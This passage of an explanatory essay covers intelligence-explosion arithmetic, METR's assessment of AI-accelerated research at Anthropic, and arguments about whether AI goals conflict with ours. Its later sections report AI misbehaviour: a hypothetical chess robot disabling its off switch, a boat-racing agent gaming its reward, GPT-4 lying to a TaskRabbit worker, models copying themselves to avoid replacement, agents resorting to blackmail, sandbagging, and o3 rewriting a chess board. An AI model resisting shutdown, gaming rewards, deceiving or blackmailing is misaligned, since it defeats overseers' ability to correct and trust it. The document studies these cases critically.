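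2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and the speed of computers would pass every finite level before the four years were up.

Now suppose that each round always takes two years, perhaps because a new chip factory takes that long to build. Computers would be four times as fast after four years, a thousand times as fast after twenty and a million times as fast after forty, but their speed would never become infinite. Larger gains wouldn't change this. If each round squared the speed, computers that started at twice some standard speed would reach 65,536 times that standard after eight years, and their speed would still be finite on every later date.

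The rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If they took a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, about 12,000 would fit into the first ten years, but their total length would have no limit, so AI would never reach infinite capability. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, even shrinking gains can suffice. Improvements of 1 point, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, though very slowly. Reaching infinity in a finite time therefore requires both a finite total length and an infinite total gain.

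Li and colleagues find something similar in a continuous model with a delay between making an improvement and using it. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth is still fast. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A system at ten times some starting level would reach a hundred times that level in about six months, ten thousand times in just over a year, and a hundred million times in about nineteen months.

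Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some improvements are quick, such as rewriting the program around a model, but they soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as AI replaced people, then settle into much faster exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

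An infinite score need not mean infinite intelligence. Ord gives the example of the average time an agent runs before it makes a mistake. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right lasts about a hundred steps, and one that gets 99.99% right lasts about ten thousand. A perfectly reliable agent would have an infinite average, but it might still be able to do only one simple job.

### What could slow the loop

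Training time becomes a problem early in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Software's third doubling takes only about 2.6 months, but training a leading model can take three months or more. By the time progress is ten times faster, software is doubling every two weeks, so a developer who trained each model from scratch would need a roughly hundredfold improvement in every run to keep up. Chan and colleagues say developers could instead repeatedly improve an existing model, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training, but that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

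Experiments also need chips, and on this point theory and evidence are more consistent with the sceptics' view. A million AI researchers can propose a million ideas, but if they have enough chips to test only a thousand, most of the ideas will have to wait. Chan and colleagues report a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which finds that the effect of a chip shortage depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, more thinking can make up for the shortage. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

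Both cases are plausible. Some methods work well only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise, so a small test would have understated its benefits. But developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might help them predict it better. The companies probably have the records that would settle the question. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much chips limit their research.

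Tasks that AI can't do could also slow its self-improvement, as in Thorstad's objection. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which progress can explode even though some tasks remain hard to automate, provided AI takes over both software and hardware research fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks would remain hard to automate.

Training data could also run short. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. This shortage matters less where a computer can check a model's answers. That is partly possible in AI research, where an agent can change some code and see whether training goes faster. Checking is harder in biology, because an experiment may take weeks and give an unclear result. An intelligence explosion could therefore make AI extraordinarily good at improving software but much less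 capable in medicine.

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. Luuk compares a perfect chooser, which always picks a useful experiment if one is available, with an agent that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The perfect chooser makes discoveries at most ten times as fast, and it comes close to ten only if nearly all the possible experiments are useless. If half of them are useful, it is 1.8 times as fast. The comparison applies to experiments done one after another, but a large workforce could do many at once if it had the equipment.

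Physical limits would eventually stop any explosion. Chips can do only a limited amount of computation with a given amount of energy, and even the best possible program can't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how far above present systems that point lies.

### Why a finite explosion could still be dangerous

Ord argues that unlimited self-improvement is hard to reach, but he says this doesn't make self-improving AI safe. Even if AI made research only ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of progress every year, while laws take years to write and pass. Safety research might speed up too, but Ord expects faster AI research to favour work that creates risks over work that reduces them. He also thinks each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, which would give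 people fewer chances to learn from systems that were only moderately dangerous.

There could even be a short explosion with r below 1, because automation adds a great many researchers at once. Chan and colleagues get their estimate of millions of AI researchers from a simple division. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that ran for up to eight hours:

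10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 million researcher-days of work per day.

They say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes today's running costs and that OpenAI would use all of this computing power for research. Even a small part of such a workforce would far outnumber the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ.

In the earlier example of r = 0.7, every doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. Suppose software was doubling once a year before automation, and automation then increases the research workforce tenfold overnight. The next doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and those after it take 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 months. Progress slows with each doubling, but five doublings still fit into the first year, which makes the software 32 times as efficient, compared with twice as efficient at the old pace. A shortage of chips for experiments would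 reduce this gain, perhaps by a lot.

People might also struggle to tell which kind of acceleration they were in. Ord describes a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. That pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity, and a few months of data can't show whether it will continue at all. In Li and colleagues' model, the amount of warning depends on the size of each advance. If progress consists of many small improvements, an ideal observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time is still left. If each advance doubles capability, someone who waits for nine of them before deciding has less than a tenth of the expected time left. Ord suggests that the leading companies report their generation times, which they could measure directly.

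Thorstad's arguments are strongest against machines thousands of times more intelligent than we are, and he may well be right about those. But a group of AI agents could break into a computer network with a much smaller advantage, because they only need to find one weakness before the people defending it do. A few years of progress compressed into one could be enough for that. Proof that r is well below 1 would still be good news, because each generation would then take longer to arrive than the one before, and people would have more time to test it.

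## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

No AI system today improves itself on its own, because a finished model's weights are fixed and people start every training run. Riemer and Peter relied heavily on this point, which is one reply to the arithmetic above, since it assumes such a loop. But AI can still speed up research while people start each run, and most of the evidence from 2026 is about that possibility.

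### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI, applies the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement to all technology in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The weak kind is common in history. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railways. Ball thinks the strong kind, in which a technology develops its successor by itself, has never happened, even with people, since parents pass on what they know but don't design their children's brains.

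The objection about fixed weights is a good argument against the claim that strong recursion has begun, but it doesn't apply to weak recursion, because a model with fixed weights can still help its developers finish the next model sooner.

Weak recursion isn't harmless either. Ball says it could make AI advance faster over the next year or so than ever before, and make the best systems more dangerous in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. He still opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI. (A ban would hit his employer hard, though he writes in a personal capacity.)

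Many cases could fall between his two categories. In a laboratory, AI might propose the experiments, run them and interpret the results, while an overworked manager approves everything without following it. A person would formally decide at every step, but this would be close to strong recursion in practice. Ball seems aware of the problem, because he wants people to stay in control "in actual fact" and not only in name. So besides knowing whether people are involved, we need to know how much of the work AI does and how much faster the whole process goes as a result.

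### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free. They also saw data that outsiders don't normally see, including the test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcounts, and spending on AI agents.

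METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a model's score can keep rising after it has reached top marks on the easier tests. METR estimates that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

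The "earlier" pace is the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Press accounts often shorten this description. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, for instance, reports that the company is working around twice as quickly as "a year ago", which sounds like a comparison between two points in time.

The confidence interval around the figure of 1.9 accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for uncertainty about how METR should have analysed them. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no change. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

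METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the confidential data, is less precise. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as before, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. The index also concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it notes that the index has sometimes understated the practical difference new models make.

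The answer depends heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, with training runs that finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore reproduce METR's result by testing the models that the company sells.

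### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company might speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring better people, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that training compute isn't the explanation, because growth in training compute didn't accelerate. Its informed guess is that perhaps 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and 80% of that increase is due to AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72.

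METR couldn't observe the same company working for a year without AI, so it had to judge AI's effect by ruling out other causes and asking staff. In informal Slack polls, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

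Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes can open a large gap between the two. Suppose AI made 55% of the research work twelve times as fast, but left the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, as slow as before. The whole would speed up by

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2 times.

With these invented shares, the staff could be right about the tasks they do with AI and METR could still be right about Anthropic.

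The staff are probably exaggerating too. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, objecting to its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, which METR went on to investigate.

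The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research thinks an earlier claim of a fourfold gain is very unlikely to be literally true. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that AI would have to help Anthropic as much as making every technical employee work four times as fast, even in meetings and when thinking. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Those are outsiders' guesses, but they are much closer to METR's figure than to the staff's.

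People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, summarised METR's finding by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR does see some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

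For now, this looks like weak recursion. Ball calls METR's study undeniably good evidence for the weak kind and sees almost no evidence for the strong kind. He suspects that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified tasks", following objectives set by human managers.

### Redactions, shares and chips

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The company had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

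McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing them could add to the risks of faster AI research. The redactions still leave the figure of 80% almost uncheckable. The estimate of 1.9 is easier to check because the public version of the report centres on the index. Full publication might not have ended the argument, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers are unsure how to combine it.

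The timing is another reason for suspicion. METR's report appeared just before Anthropic's planned initial public offering, which could be the largest ever, and evidence that the company has doubled its pace would appeal to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as putting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

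But METR is funded by donations, and McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. Anthropic's earlier public statements were also cautious. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

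A company that wanted to advertise its speed would be unlikely to withhold that. But Anthropic also has a reason to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and crossing it would attract scrutiny. Because Anthropic has motives both to overstate and to understate the effect, we can't infer from them which way any given number is biased.

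People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the company's September document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The amended prospectus, filed a few days before METR's report, says that Anthropic "may imminently" meet the definition. In UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company says it has not found that any current model crosses the threshold and is still evaluating the data. It also admits that it hasn't always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the report and the policy together show that Anthropic is already past the threshold.

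The uncertainty comes partly from the tests. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in August because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning that better models no longer score noticeably higher. METR had a similar problem with publicly available models. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

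Ball mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics, some of whom observe that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully resolve this objection, because Anthropic's agents also need chips to write code, design experiments and analyse the results. Every leading laboratory has enormously increased the computing power it uses to run trained models since METR's baseline period.

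AI and chips overlap as explanations because the AI that helped with the research ran on chips. But how much each contributed affects whether the acceleration can last. If every increase in pace requires much more spending, acceleration will last only as long as investors keep paying. It could continue without that extra money if better software lets the same chips do more research. Attributing 80% of the acceleration to "AI" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

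Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Nearly all of this spending is still to come, so it can't explain the acceleration since October 2025, but it suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect software alone to keep up the pace.

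### Why more code need not mean more progress

Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company accepts into its shared codebase. Tom's Hardware notes that such figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company first filed to go public. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

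The 80% is a share, so it doesn't measure speed. A team that used to write 100 lines of code a day could have AI write 80 of them, then spend all the time it saves checking those 80 lines. AI's share would rise from zero to 80%, but the project would move no faster. The quarter of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure speed either, because it may be the easiest quarter, or the part that people would have finished quickly anyway. The rise from under 1% is still impressive, and it is the figure to watch for anyone worried about strong recursion.

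The test with the training code measures the speed of only one program. It is an ideal task for AI because every attempt quickly gets a clear score, but much of research is deciding what to try when no such score exists.

Anthropic's more informative claim is that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

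How much faster would research go with eight times as much code? A common formula in economics combines two kinds of work as

output = code^a × other work^(1−a),

where a is the share of working time that goes into code. Suppose everything else a researcher does stays the same. If code takes half the time, output rises by 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times. If it takes a quarter, output rises by 8^0.25 ≈ 1.7 times. Even a huge increase in one ingredient has a limited effect when the others don't grow.

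Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, did a more careful version of this exercise. He tried several standard economic models, assuming that each new line of code is worth as much as a line from before 2025. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

The weak assumption is that every line is equally useful. If AI takes eight lines to do what a person would do in two, the amount of useful code has only doubled, and with a at one half the formula gives 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4. People also write different things when code is easier to produce. An engineer might now have an agent write a program to make one chart for one meeting, which nobody would have done by hand. That program counts in full towards the eightfold increase but contributes almost nothing to the next model.

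Kwa's result also concerns researchers' output, and researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. This is another reason a large increase in code is compatible with METR's much smaller estimate for the company as a whole.

### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

AI could speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, makes this sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology. But he calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

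A simple example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows what a weak loop looks like. Suppose an improvement of 10 points in AI speeds up research enough to bring one further point, which in turn brings a tenth of a point, and so on:

10 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 11.1.

The loop is real, but it adds only about a ninth to the original improvement and then fades. For the loop to sustain itself, each gain would have to lead to another at least as large, so the loop would need to be ten times as strong.

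Naam's central claim is therefore compatible with METR's finding. AI may have doubled the pace of research, and the pace may now stay there. He argues that progress keeps getting harder and needs exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep research from slowing down. Anthropic's enormous contracts for computing power fit his argument quite well.

Another part of Naam's case, his claim in late September that there were no signs of acceleration, has held up less well. It was defensible given the public models, but METR's data on unreleased models contradict it, unless one of the analyses at the low end of METR's range is correct. Naam did warn that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be underestimating it too.

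METR looked for bottlenecks and found no strong evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would prevent further progress within twelve months. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This is probably its least secure conclusion. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current one. Anthropic also removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so Naam can't compare it with his own.

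Giving AI a whole project is a more direct test of how much research it can do by itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

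Two projects is a small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since July. The judges weren't neutral, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the agents could build and run the experiments but couldn't turn them into research that experts on the question would accept, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR. As long as this remains true, human judgement will limit how fast research can go, however quickly the agents work.

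OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

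## Would an AI system have goals that conflict with ours?

Anthropic's caution about letting Claude build its successors makes sense only if Claude might do something that Anthropic doesn't want. Many sceptics think this worry comes from mistaking machines for people.

### A drive that machines never needed

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, objects that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. It says people confuse the two because they went together in our ancestors, violent primates among whom clever individuals rose in the group and had more offspring. Natural selection also gave animals their survival instinct, the article argues, and AI never went through natural selection. Even in animals, intelligence and the drive to dominate don't always go together. Orangutans are among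 the most intelligent, yet they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), LeCun told an Indian audience in February of that year that machines will desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them", and that of course we won't.

Riemer and Peter think models have only the goals that people give them. They add that nothing happens inside a model once the prompt and the program that runs it in a loop are gone.

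The mathematician and economist Michael Edesess makes a similar argument about the Bing chatbot that told the reporter Kevin Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had asked it about its dark desires. In *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, Edesess (2026) argues that the chatbot continued the conversation the way romance novels do, and so did exactly what its designers built it to do. But Microsoft didn't intend its search assistant to urge users to leave their spouses, and the company couldn't explain the behavior when Roose phoned.

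These are good arguments against expecting a machine to crave power as a dictator does, but most people who fear losing control don't rely on that idea. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, notes that even animals often seek dominance as a means to something else, such as the largest share of the food. A machine might likewise gain power because power is useful for its task. Selection could also start later, if agents copied themselves across the internet with small variations. The agents that were hardest to remove would then remain, whatever their designers had wanted.

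### Ability and goals are separate

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Under this thesis, a machine could plan better than any human general and care only about chess.

LeCun and Zador accept the orthogonality thesis, writing that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They disagree with Bostrom about whether people will manage to set the goals they intend.

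Philosophers in the tradition of Kant reject the thesis. As Müller explains, they have argued that a more rational being also understands better what is moral and is better able to act on it. If so, a superintelligent machine should be kind. The argument is hard to test, because a model that explains an obligation well may still not act on it. Even if it is right, it offers limited comfort, since a machine with firm moral views might overrule us.

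The thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but not how likely each one is. Developers don't choose goals at random, so we can't infer much about what their methods will produce from the mere possibility of a highly intelligent machine with a monstrous goal.

### The chess robot and its off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. He claimed that unless the designers of a chess-playing robot take special precautions, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

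Here is the reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose the robot's only aim is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win 1,000 if it keeps running. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. If the robot accepts this risk, it can expect

0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins.

If the chess robot can disable its off switch in the time it takes to win five games, it can expect to win 995. A robot that chooses the option with more expected wins will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies if its goal is curing cancer or making paper clips. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a system the same intermediate reasons, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble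 understanding the idea.

The calculation depends on details that the nephew may have missed. Suppose the robot cares only about winning the current game, and the chance of a shutdown during that game is one in a thousand. Then disabling the switch raises its chance of winning by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the distraction might lower it by more than that. To disable the switch, the robot must also know about it, be able to reach it, and not care about anything besides winning, such as having its owner's permission.

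Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes this step of the argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She points out that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. She is right that intelligent agents don't have to behave this way. But that person also cares about friends, the law and getting home on time, and fetching coffee is a small task with a clear end. Her example is less reassuring about agents that have open-ended tasks and whose other values nobody can verify.

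Mitchell also mentions a suggestion by the writer Ted Chiang that the idea of a single-minded machine really describes corporations, which pursue shareholder value whatever the consequences. If that description is fair, corporations are also an example of something that acts ruthlessly without a survival instinct of its own, although the people inside them have one.

Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that survival can't be a subgoal. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so everything it meets is good or bad for it. In his view, a machine would need a similarly precarious body before it could care about anything. He adds that such a machine would be a poor servant and would refuse if someone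 tried to send it to Mars.

He may be right about what caring requires, but the chess robot doesn't need to care. Computer worms copy themselves with no stake in their own survival.

Instrumental convergence also has a possible remedy. *The Off-Switch Game* is a small mathematical model of a robot that can disable its switch and a person who can press it. The result depends on whether the robot is certain about what the person wants. In an invented example, the robot has a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it can expect

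0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it leaves the switch alone, an owner who knows which case applies will stop the bad plan, and it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot does better by letting its owner decide. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, and the owner would wrongly stop it one time in ten, leaving the switch alone is worth only 9 on average. The robot then has a reason to disable the switch again.

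Russell's uncertain machines are based on this idea. It shows that resistance to shutdown results from a particular design, not from intelligence itself. But in the model, designers can decide what the robot is uncertain about. Developers who train a neural network have far less direct control over that.

### The boat that would not race

OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped to found Anthropic, described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for completing it. OpenAI assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them again and again. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went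 the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each target is worth 10 points, a two-minute race hits 20 targets, and each ten-second circle in the lagoon hits three. The race earns 200 points and two minutes of circling earns 360, so training leads the program to circle in the lagoon.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a "shaping" reward, given for steps toward a goal so that an agent learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of a potential-based reward, the designer assigns a value to each position on the course, and the boat gains or loses points only when that value changes. A boat that moves from 0 to 10 to 20 and back to 0 gains 20 points and then loses them, so circling earns nothing. This works on a racecourse because everyone agrees what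 progress looks like, but it is much harder to assign such values to "being helpful".

The score that developers use to train a system is rarely a perfect substitute for the outcome they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* is a theoretical paper about pairs of reward functions, such as that score and that outcome. A pair is "unhackable" if improving on one function can never mean doing worse on the other. If a system may use any strategy, including ones that act partly at random, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the functions rates every strategy the same, which makes that function useless. If the system can choose only from a finite list of strategies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem shows that loopholes nearly always exist, but not how often training will find them or how much harm they would do.

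Clark and Amodei suggested having programs imitate people or learn from human feedback. Developers now do both with language models, but human approval is a substitute measure too, because people sometimes approve answers that only look right.

### Does it matter whose goal it is?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, finds the boat example reassuring. In TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, he argues that AI goes wrong because of flaws or contradictions in the goals we give it, not because it has become independent. Clever people find loopholes in regulations all the time, but when a machine does something similar, he says, computer scientists can reprogram it.

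He is right about the boat. But if the boat had acquired "a goal of its own" to circle the lagoon, it would have steered the same course, caught fire just as often and scored just as high. Whether a system has a goal of its own makes no difference to the damage it does while it is running.

Developers can correct a faulty goal if they notice the fault and the system doesn't interfere. The boat couldn't interfere, because nothing in its world represented programmers or training runs. Omohundro's argument implies trouble with systems that can foresee the correction, since a robot whose goal is to win has as much reason to avoid a new goal as to avoid being switched off. An ordinary mistake in the goal could therefore lead such a system to resist correction without ever "becoming independent".

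The distinction also affects how people can find the fault. Anyone can find a badly worded instruction by reading the prompt, but a tendency that a model learned in training appears only in some situations, so researchers have to construct such situations and see what the model does.

### Stories from the laboratory

The most famous stories from these experiments are partly wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often said that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha and lied that it had a vision impairment. The model did come up with the lie itself, but according to Quanta Magazine, the transcripts show that researchers told it to use TaskRabbit, gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and dealt with the worker on its behalf.

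Hinton told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it, and that it really didn't want to be shut down. The transcripts the magazine found come from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email that said the company was dropping this goal and explained how the model might copy itself.

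Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 put 16 models from several companies into fictional jobs as agents. In the best-known scenario, the agent discovered from an email that an employee who might block its objective was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that the models normally refused harmful requests but sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they couldn't reach their goals ethically. The researchers thought the similar results across companies pointed to a fundamental risk. They also said they had deliberately limited the models' choices, so the study measured what models do when harm is almost the only way to succeed. It can't show how often an agent in a real office would be in that position or what it would do there.

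### Lessons from apes

The fullest criticism of this research comes from inside the British government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers were thrilled. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

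Research on "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) has similar weaknesses, in their view. Much of it appears in blog posts, and as far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had been peer reviewed. Striking single cases get much more attention than the caveats. The people doing this research mostly belong to a small, tight-knit community that already expects very powerful AI soon, which makes them more prone to see the behavior they fear.

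Many studies also lack a control condition, a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one well-known experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did, as one would expect if they were following instructions. In another study, models played chess against a far stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, though such moves may just be bad ones.

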